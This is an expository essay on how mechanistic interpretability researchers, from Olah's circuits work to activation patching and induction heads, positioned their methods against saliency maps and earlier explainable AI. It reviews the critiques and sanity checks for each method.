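# How mechanistic interpretability researchers positioned their work against earlier explainable AI

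## Saliency maps, their failures, and why Olah wanted a new name

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network by the algorithms its internal parts implement. Chris Olah, who researched interpretability at Google Brain, OpenAI and then Anthropic, coined the name. An older and larger field, explainable AI (XAI), already tried to explain the outputs of AI systems to people, and many researchers use "interpretability" for that whole field. Olah, Anthropic and later Neel Nanda, who wrote a popular guide to the subject, presented mechanistic work as different from earlier methods, especially saliency maps, which are heatmaps that mark the parts of an input that most affected the output. How different it is depends partly on what explainable AI included around 2018 and how badly saliency maps had performed by then.

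### Explainable AI around 2018

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly each neuron in one layer influences the neurons in the next. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers the neurons produce for a particular input. A gradient is a derivative that measures how fast one quantity in the network, usually the score for some output class, would change if another, such as the brightness of one pixel, changed by a tiny amount.

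Saliency maps are computed from gradients. They are one kind of feature attribution, a family of methods that score each part of the input by its influence on the output. Two other feature attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, were already in wide use. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the responses, using the coefficients as scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It treats the input features as players in a team and scores each one by the average change in the prediction when that feature joins some combination of the others.

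Other researchers were looking inside the network. Some trained probes, small classifiers that test whether a network's activations carry some piece of information, such as the grammatical role of a word. Others studied single neurons and found some that tracked sentiment or syntax. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), gradient-based saliency dominated in computer vision, while people who studied language models borrowed it only occasionally and relied mostly on probes, neuron analysis and similar tools. Explainable AI in 2018 therefore included more than heatmaps, although someone working on image models could easily have thought otherwise.

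All of these methods face the problem of faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. A person looking at a heatmap can judge only whether it is plausible, and a heatmap that highlights the dog in a photograph looks plausible whether or not the model used the dog.

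### A case the gradient gets wrong

The basic saliency map takes the score S(x) that the network gives to one class and assigns to each input xᵢ the value

Mᵢ(x) = |∂S(x)/∂xᵢ|

that is, the size of the derivative, without its sign. A pixel gets a high value if a small change to it would move the score a lot in either direction.

A small change is not always the relevant one. Take a function of two inputs,

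f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. (Many networks apply this function at every neuron.) With both inputs at 0, the ReLU term is 1 and f = 0. With both inputs at 1, the term is ReLU(−1) = 0 and f = 1. The two inputs have together taken the output from 0 to 1. But now nudge x₁ from 1 to 1.01. The quantity inside the ReLU moves from −1 to −1.01, the ReLU still gives 0, and f does not move. The derivative with respect to x₁ is therefore zero, and by symmetry so is the derivative with respect to x₂. The saliency map is blank.

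Researchers call this saturation. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, does not help, since 1 × 0 is still 0. Deleting one input at a time also fails, because either input suffices without the other, so f(0, 1) is still 1. Saturation also occurs in smooth functions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only about 0.034 at x = 1.

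The usual fix is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and multiplies it by the change in each input. In the two-input example, starting from (0, 0), the gradient on each input is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so each input receives ½ and the scores add up to the full change of 1. Starting from (1, 0) instead, both inputs receive 0 because f was already 1 at the start. Both results are correct, but they explain changes from different starting points, so Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline as a modelling choice that authors have to report.

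### The randomisation tests

The best-known evidence against saliency maps concerns a different failure. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, mostly at Google Brain, observed that some saliency maps look strikingly similar to the output of a classical edge detector, which uses no model or training data. They reasoned that if a method explains a model, its output should change when the model does, and they designed two tests based on this principle.

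In the weight-randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a saliency map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from output to input, and also one at a time. The largest network they tested was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the label-randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so a map that looks the same for it and for a network trained on the correct labels cannot explain anything about how images relate to labels.

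They compared maps using several measures. Spearman rank correlation, computed with and without the signs of the scores, measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) is a standard measure of likeness between images. They also computed the correlation between the two maps' histograms of gradients, which summarise the edges in each picture.

Guided backpropagation failed because its pictures stayed the same however much of the network the team destroyed. The method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, which makes the pictures crisp and attractive. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by a coarser map, also failed. That coarser map, Grad-CAM, is computed from gradients at the last convolutional layer. It passed when used alone, as did the plain gradient.

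Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. On a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network had their weights randomized, and similarity measures that ignore sign stayed high. Rank correlation that kept the signs dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues explained that both methods roughly multiply the input by a gradient, so the input shows through even when the gradient is noise. They also showed why edges appear in a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel in such a network depends only on which neighbouring units are active, and that pattern is the same across a uniform patch but different at a boundary.

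The plain gradient passed this paper's checks, and the methods that failed outright were refinements that people liked for their looks. This is a narrower finding than that saliency maps do not work, which is how the paper is easily remembered. Passing does not establish much, though, since the plain gradient also returns a blank map in the two-input example above. Sarpong and Commey describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right.

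### Objections to the tests

Later critics attributed some of the failures to the tests. In an early objection from 2018, Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly argued that integrated gradients passes the cumulative weight test if one compares signed scores, as the mixed result above would suggest.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of task. Because a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, a random network may already respond mainly to the digit, and a trained one certainly should, so a good method could give similar maps for both. They called the task a confounder because it shapes both the trained model and the images on which the maps are compared. They built tasks where the right answer is known and differs from what a random network would pick out. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and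 a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A network fine-tuned on such pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for the random one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld still held that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubted that a test both methods can pass is much help in choosing between them.

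Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a discrepancy. They took the 30 image regions that each method scored highest, replaced them one after another with a blurred copy, and measured how far the network's prediction fell. On this test guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, which is the reverse of the order under weight randomisation. They offered two reasons:

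- SSIM contains a term for how two maps vary together, and for unrelated noise that term is near zero. A method that outputs pure noise therefore gets an excellent score, and gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise.
- Randomising the top of a network leaves much of it working. If the lower layers ignore a patch of lake, no set of random weights above them can make the network respond to the lake. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer; in one of these, randomising a layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should hardly have changed.

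They advised using the test as a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation changes a map at all, not to rank methods. I think their first reason is the more damaging because it applies to any network.

 The blurring test has weaknesses of its own, as they admit, since a half-blurred photograph is unlike anything the network saw in training.

Such disagreement is common. Shanklin and colleagues compare several measures of faithfulness and prove that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose an explanation of the two-input function's output f(1, 1) = 1 names only x₁. One measure, sufficiency, keeps only the named input and checks whether the output stays the same. Since f(1, 0) is 1, the explanation gets a perfect score. Another measure, comprehensiveness, deletes the named input and checks how much the output drops. Since f(0, 1) is also 1, the same explanation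 scores zero.

Researchers still use the weight test despite these problems. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repaired versions, one that uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise and one that avoids the biased similarity measures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists the test among its measures of fidelity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to a new attribution method as a "complementary diagnostic tool" while acknowledging its published shortcomings. The test now has roughly the role that Binder and colleagues recommended.

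### Olah's criticism in 2018, and the name

Olah had criticised saliency maps in print, for different reasons, some months before the randomisation tests appeared. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) treated them as a poor interface. It argued that individual pixels are a doubtful unit of explanation because a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours, changes with brightness and contrast, and is remote from a concept like "labrador retriever". A traditional map also covers only one class at a time and doesn't let the user look further into any point.

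To address this, they applied attribution to the hidden layers, the ones between input and output. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, they paired each neuron's activation with a synthetic image of what that neuron responds to. A user could then ask whether a floppy ear detected at some position had contributed to the label "labrador retriever", and which detectors in earlier layers had contributed to detecting the ear.

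They estimated a neuron's effect on the output by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This is gradient-times-input applied to hidden neurons instead of the input. It has the same weakness, so x₁ and x₂ in the worked example would still both score zero if they were hidden neurons. For some displays, they also altered the gradient of one type of layer to remove checkerboard noise. Guided backpropagation also alters gradients during the backward pass.

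Olah and colleagues wrote that existing attribution methods were probably all somewhat wrong, that recent work suggested many were unreliable, and that any better method could replace theirs. They trusted attribution between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear. They also reported, from experience with the tool rather than a measured comparison, that across longer distances attribution to high-level features had been more consistent than attribution to the input. So in early 2018 Olah objected to pixels as the unit of attribution and to static heatmaps, but still used attribution itself.

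Olah explained the new name in two 2024 Twitter posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote in their reference list. Olah recalled introducing "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the work on circuits, groups of connected features inside a network, from much of what others were doing around 2018, "notably saliency maps". Many colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of such maps. Shortly before Olah left, a senior colleague whom saliency maps had put off the subject remarked that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a term that would get people like this to reconsider the field. At OpenAI the term came to stand for a more definite goal, understanding how a network's weights correspond to algorithms. The 2020 essay "Zoom In" used the word "mechanistic" publicly in that sense.

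This is a recollection from some six years after the events, and the colleague's side of the conversation is not on record. It fits the published evidence, since the team behind the randomisation tests came largely from the same laboratory. But the only rival method the quoted posts name is saliency maps. They do not mention probes or neuron-level studies of language models, which researchers were already using to look inside networks in 2018.

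## What circuits research set out to explain instead

Olah's new name went with a research programme that he, Cammarata and colleagues set out in the March 2020 essay *Zoom In*. They wrote that most interpretability research tries to give simple explanations of an entire network's behaviour. They proposed instead to study single neurons and even single weights, spending thousands of hours on it if necessary. They compared this approach to the microscope, which gave biologists a new object of study, the cell, as well as a sharper view of animals.

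The body of the essay does not discuss saliency maps. The word "saliency" appears only in the title of a 2013 paper in the reference list, and "mechanistic" appears only in the author notes, which describe Olah's first attempts in 2018 to understand neurons through their weights. The contrast the essay draws fits saliency maps rather poorly, because a saliency map explains one prediction rather than the entire network.

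### Features, circuits and universality

Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted sum of the activations of the neurons in a layer, and the simplest direction is a single neuron. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network consisting of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights between them. The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in networks trained on different tasks.

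Researchers disagreed about even the first claim. Some thought it almost trivial that networks contain neurons for ears or wheels. Others thought that networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns people cannot see, and that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistakes. The essay therefore had to show that at least one neuron detects what it seems to detect.

### The curve detector

The main example comes from InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, the image classifier that Olah had studied in 2018. An early layer called 3b contains a family of ten neurons that appear to detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves:

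1. Feature visualisation: when they optimised an image to make one of the neurons fire as strongly as possible, they got a curve.
2. Dataset examples: the photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation.
3. Synthetic examples: the neurons fire for drawn curves near the right orientation, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
4. Joint tuning: as they rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing and its neighbour in the family took over.
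5. Feature implementation: the weights leading into the neurons spell out a way of detecting curves.
6. Feature use: the later neurons that take input from them detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. Handwritten circuits: someone who sets all the weights by hand, following the same design, gets neurons that behave much like the originals.

Only the last three rest on weights. Several of the others are standard in visual neuroscience.

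The fifth argument shows what reading an algorithm from weights involves. A neuron in 3b adds up nearby activations from the layer before it, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a ReLU to the total. For any one earlier neuron, these weights form a 5×5 grid W, with one weight for each relative position. The earlier neuron contributes

Σ Wᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is how strongly it fires at position (i, j). The layer before contains cruder curve detectors. In the grid that links a crude detector to a 3b neuron of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, and the weights around them are near zero or slightly negative. In the grid from a crude detector of the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

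Suppose, for example, that five cells lie on the arc, each with weight 1 in the first grid and −1 in the second. A curve with the right orientation makes the matching crude detector fire at all five cells, for a total of 5. A fragment covering two cells gives 2. A curve facing the other way makes the opposite detector fire and gives −5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The 3b neuron thus checks each point along a curve for a small piece of curve with the right orientation.

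The real grids have more structure than this. When the two orientations differ slightly, the weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that lines up better, and the whole pattern rotates with the orientation of the neurons. This structure would be hard to get by accident. However, InceptionV1 computes this step in two stages, and the published grids multiply the stages together and ignore a ReLU between them. Many smaller weights also remained unexplained.

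A more basic limitation is that readers can't interpret an arc of positive weights unless they already know what the earlier neuron detects. Researchers learned that largely by looking at images, so the arguments from weights depend on the other arguments.

The handwritten circuit is less exposed to this problem. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the hand-built neurons approximate the learned ones across a range of curve radii and orientations. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, 2024) note that the original circuit involves about 50,000 parameters, and they regard the copy as a severe test because a false account would probably have failed it. Their judgment seems fair, although two networks can give similar responses by different steps, and the comparison used drawn curves rather than photographs.

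The results were messier for photographs. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined one of the ten neurons closely. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations, and the strongest activations did come from curves. But weak activations are far more common than strong ones, and curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. The team attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noise, partly because further analysis revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

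That further analysis was a form of attribution that multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight. This gives each activation's exact contribution, because the neuron's input is a weighted sum. The team then used feature visualisation to turn the result into a picture. This step is less reliable, because the picture shows what would most excite those earlier neurons, not what was in the photograph. The team also reported that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could change the activation by several standard deviations, and called the neurons fragile.

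### Interpretability as a natural science

Olah and colleagues thought interpretability had no agreed way to judge results. Researchers from deep learning wanted benchmarks, and those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues objected that the field's standards often measured whether a method was useful rather than whether its findings were true. They proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism and making claims about it that evidence could refute.

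They proposed a test of understanding: anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. The randomisation tests for saliency maps also altered weights, but only to see whether the explanation would change. The circuits test requires a researcher to predict how the network itself will change, which is much harder to get right by luck. *Zoom In* describes this test but doesn't report any results from it. One of the paper's examples is a circuit that processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways, each inhibiting the other, before merging them. The team planned to edit that circuit's weights in a later article.

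They admitted that this rigour limited them to claims about circuits, which are much smaller in scope than claims about a model's behaviour. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break the larger claims down into smaller ones. The essay gives no example of a whole behaviour explained this way, and the effort is considerable. Cammarata and colleagues expected the curve family to take a week, and it took months, though they added that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance.

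Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are another obstacle. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can read separately. The essay attributes some of these neurons to what it calls superposition. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next it spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. This saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to try to separate the mixed features.

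The team described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other low-level feature in four families of vision network. They wrote that if the claim turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

### Feature visualisation under test

Of the seven arguments, the one from feature visualisation has attracted the most direct experimental criticism. The method usually starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels so that the chosen neuron fires more. Each step follows the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels, the same kind of derivative that a saliency map displays. Olah and colleagues held that the resulting image establishes a causal link, since everything in it is there because it made the neuron fire more.

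In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much people learn from synthetic feature visualizations. Participants saw reference images for a unit in InceptionV1 and then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it. With synthetic reference images they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With ordinary photographs that strongly excite the unit, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster. Experts did no better than lay people.

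In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualisations help people identify what causes a unit to activate. They showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asked which would activate the unit more. Feature visualisations should be especially useful for this task if they isolate causes. People were right about two thirds of the time with feature visualisations and equally often with photographs as references, compared with 60% with no reference images. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports similar human experiments on nine networks. Larger models and datasets did not improve interpretability, and the newest networks appeared less interpretable than older ones, so InceptionV1 may be a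 favourable case.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, went further and built networks whose visualisations are false. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. Add a classifier E that outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during visualisation. With a very large constant k, their circuit amounts to

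A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E = 1, so the first term vanishes and A equals F. During visualisation, E = 0, so the second term vanishes and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues made this change to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

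Nobody expects ordinary training to produce this exact circuit, so they also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. If the visualisation for "cat" explains how the network handles cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. It did not in the first two thirds of the layers, where activations for cat photographs were about as similar to those for the cat visualisation as to those for photographs of other classes. Similarity rose only in the last third. The test covered class units at the end of the network, so it does not directly refute the claims about curve detectors, which are near the beginning.

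They also proved a limit on what can be predicted about a function from only its highest and lowest values and where they occur. Guessing the midpoint everywhere is never wrong by more than half the range, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even when the function is known to be a neural network. They recommended using feature visualisation to explore a network, always alongside other methods, but not to confirm hypotheses.

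*Zoom In* had already combined feature visualisation with six other arguments. Reading the weights also offers some protection that pictures do not, because a researcher who traced the connections into unit A would find the classifier E. Still, Olah and colleagues had called feature visualisation plus dataset examples "already quite a strong argument", and they used such evidence to label the neurons whose weights they then read. Geirhos and colleagues observed that by 2023 researchers understood the reliability of saliency maps relatively well, while feature visualisation still lacked good sanity checks.

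### The weights as a finite description

Olah explicitly drew the comparison with saliency maps in a short June 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The essay starts from the curse of dimensionality, which means that the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input values. With 100 inputs that can each take ten values, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, so nobody can understand a network by checking them all.

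Olah listed some ways around the problem of having too many possible inputs to try. Researchers can study toy networks with few inputs, or study how a network behaves near one particular input, which is roughly what saliency maps do. They can also study the parameters, which are a finite description of what the network does on every input. Programmers do something similar when they reverse engineer a compiled program by reading its code instead of trying every input.

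The two-input function from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), is a small example of this. Its saliency map at (1, 1) is blank, but the formula shows that f rises with the sum of the inputs until that sum reaches 1, then stays flat. This description holds for every input and doesn't require choosing a baseline.

Whether the argument applies to large networks depends on the analogy with programs. Olah compared a network's parameters to a compiled program, its activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or direction to a variable. People eventually make sense of operating systems, so size alone does not rule out understanding a network. The analogy is weakest for variables. An instruction such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, and a weight is meaningless to someone who does not know which features it connects. Programmers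 can usually divide memory into separate variables because tidy layouts suit both people and hardware. Olah argued that activation functions such as ReLU similarly make networks more likely to represent one feature per neuron, but conceded that many neurons are polysemantic and that the approach's success seems to depend on finding separable parts.

The analogy therefore supports the claim that researchers can learn about all inputs at once from the weights, but only if they can first divide activations into parts they understand. Until then, they find out what a feature means by trying inputs, so the curse of dimensionality returns. This is why Olah and colleagues could not rule out that some other, rare stimulus also activates the curve detectors. The comparison fits saliency maps, which explain one input at a time, but not probes, which researchers train on activations from many inputs.

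### Where to draw the line

Nanda (2022), in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, kept the analogy with programs and placed mechanistic work inside the broader field of interpretability, noting both overlaps and differences. Nanda wrote that the broader field has no clear consensus on its goals or on the right standards of evidence, and also called the mechanistic terms "feature" and "circuit" fuzzy. Nanda cautioned that the curve detector example generalises only so far, because the idea that each neuron corresponds to one feature seemed mostly true of InceptionV1 but at best slightly true of transformers, the networks behind modern language models.

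Philosophers have since tried to make the boundary sharper. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field needs their help to clarify its concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a definition with four conditions. A mechanistic explanation must be:

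- model-level, so that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it (reading a chatbot's written reasoning does not count);
- ontic, so that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to handy rules of thumb;
- causal-mechanistic, so that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps;
- falsifiable, a condition they leave largely undeveloped.

A saliency map arguably meets three of these conditions. It concerns the model, the gradients it displays are real quantities, and the randomisation tests showed one way to refute it. It fails the third condition because it shows no steps between the pixels and the output. A feature visualisation on its own fails for the same reason, so the definition does not just favour the methods circuits researchers use.

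Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. Mechanistic work aims for explanatory faithfulness, which researchers cannot establish by comparing outputs alone.

Kästner and Crook instead draw the boundary by research strategy. In their view, most explainable AI follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, matching a method to each user and situation, while mechanistic researchers coordinate many methods to work out how a system is organised. Both approaches can use the same methods, so a saliency map could be one tool in a mechanistic investigation, much as attribution was for Cammarata and colleagues. Kästner and Crook consider the two approaches complementary.

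Circuits researchers' best example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a "phone" label on it. A heatmap could show that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and would have let them predict it.

Kästner and Crook value mechanistic work because they expect it to explain how a system works as a whole. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues had given up explaining whole networks to make small claims they could test. Kästner and Crook's main case study, the work on InceptionV1, covers the first five layers of one image classifier, so their argument, like *Zoom In*, relies on the hope that enough small explanations will eventually add up to a large one.

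## Causal interventions as the standard of evidence, and who used them first

Olah's team spent months reading the weights of one family of neurons in an image classifier. Researchers who moved on to language models relied more on causal interventions, in which they change an activation while the network runs and measure the effect on the output. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda still called reverse engineering the weights the gold standard of evidence, and rated interventions a bit less rigorous but much easier to apply to real models. Interventions also answered sceptics better than a convincing picture could. But language researchers outside the field were using interventions before mechanistic interpretability researchers adopted them.

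### Patching one activation

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should end with "Mary", and GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes it correctly. To find out which parts of the model are responsible, researchers write a second prompt that differs in one word: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to". This one should end with "John". They call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, and they score each run by

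m = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word before converting the scores to probabilities. If the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John", the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John".

Activation patching then takes four steps. The numbers here are illustrative.

1. Run the clean prompt and save all the activations. Suppose m = +3.
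2. Run the corrupted prompt. Suppose m = −3.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run and let the later layers continue from there. Suppose m = +1.5.
4. Repeat the third step for every other activation of interest.

Patching this one activation moved m by 4.5, which closed 75% of the gap of 6 between the two runs.

Nanda (2023) ran this experiment in *Attribution Patching* on GPT-2 Small's residual stream, a running total for each word, to which each layer adds its output. In the early layers, only patching the name in the second clause had an effect, which is unsurprising because the prompts differ only there. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved straight from that name to the final word, "to", where the model makes its prediction, skipping the words between.

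Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, had already used patching to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that copy information from one word's position to another. According to Nanda's glossary, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others carry this information to the final position, and a last group copies the name that is not repeated. Nanda had expected the model to boost the right name and was surprised that it suppresses the wrong one. A few heads make the correct answer less likely.

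### What a patch leaves open

Patching reveals only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts above call for a name, so the experiment can't show how the model determines that a name should come next. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds the parts that deal with the language.

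The results also hold only for the kind of prompt tested. In *How to think about activation patching*, Nanda noted that the heads in the John and Mary circuit could be doing something completely different on other text. Nanda thought nearly all circuits research on transformers was limited in this way, and that the curve detectors came closest to a general result.

What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Clean-to-corrupted patching tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and corrupted-to-clean patching tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree, much as sufficiency and comprehensiveness did for the two-input function in the first section. With (1, 1) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one, each input is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the output required both inputs, each would be necessary and neither sufficient.

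An activation that is sufficient to restore a model's answer may still be only a small part of the circuit that produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Patching the neuron's activation from a clean run into a corrupted run restores the answer by itself, because that activation already reflects the head's output. A researcher who patched only in this direction would miss the head.

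A patch can also raise m by damaging the model. If it removes all information about the two names, the two logits become equal and m rises from −3 to 0, which counts as restoring 50% of the gap. Such damage could account for most, but not all, of the 75% in the example. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

The opposite error, underestimating a component's importance, occurs when other components can do the same job. If researchers disable one of the heads that copy the name, backup heads in later layers partly take over. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head can look less than a third as important as it is.

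These difficulties leave researchers with many choices, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found little consensus on how to make them. One early variant corrupted the prompt with random noise. With slightly less noise than its inventors used, the model can still answer correctly, so patching has no lost performance to restore.

### The subspace illusion

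The examples so far replace everything a component outputs. But researchers think that many features correspond to directions, so they also patch along a single direction. Let a and b be a component's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and let v be a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

b + (v·a − v·b)v

This gives b the clean value along v and leaves everything else about it unchanged.

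*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace can produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Suppose a component has two activations. The first differs between the prompts, but no later part of the network depends on it. The second can change the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. For example, let the component's activations be a = (1, 0) on one prompt and b = (−1, 0) on the other. The network doesn't use this component to distinguish the prompts, and patching the whole component correctly shows no effect, because the second activation stays at 0.

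Suppose a researcher instead patches along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference v·a − v·b is √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to b and produces (0, 1). The second activation is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the output changes. The researcher would conclude that the model represents the name along v, but the patch created a pathway the model was not using.

Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small on the John and Mary task. They used gradient descent to search for the direction whose patch has the largest effect, and found one that seemed to encode the position of a name, in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They argue that similar directions probably exist in many layers, and that these directions explain an earlier finding that edits to facts in language models can succeed even in layers that do not appear to store the fact.

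They concede that the layer might contain two representations of the name that normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them, but they consider this implausible as a general explanation. They do not reject patching along directions, since they found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role in the circuit. Their result shows that an intervention can prove a change caused an effect without proving that the model ordinarily works that way. They place it in a line of "interpretability illusions" that includes the randomisation tests of saliency maps. The comparison is apt because in both cases a result looked right until a separate experiment showed that it did not describe the model.

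### How Anthropic graded its evidence

Interventions become harder to interpret as models grow, and Anthropic's best-known early paper on language models reported this openly. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head finds the earlier A, looks at what came next and raises the probability of B. Their hypothesis was that such heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

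They studied 34 transformers during training and disabled individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed in a narrow window early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same window. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement moved with them. They then graded their best evidence for two claims, separately for three groups of models:

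| Claim | Small, attention layers only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

(MLP layers are the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention layers in a standard transformer.)

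The evidence is weakest for large models, the ones Olsson and colleagues ultimately wanted to understand. They acknowledged that something else happening in the same training window could explain the correlation. They published anyway because they expected indirect evidence to become common in interpretability and wanted to set a norm of reporting it.

Analysing weights was too complicated in models with MLP layers, so they also settled for defining induction heads by behaviour. A head qualifies if it continues the pattern in a repeated sequence of random tokens, which the model cannot complete from memory. But this definition does not show whether a head in a large model works by the mechanism they had read from the weights of small models.

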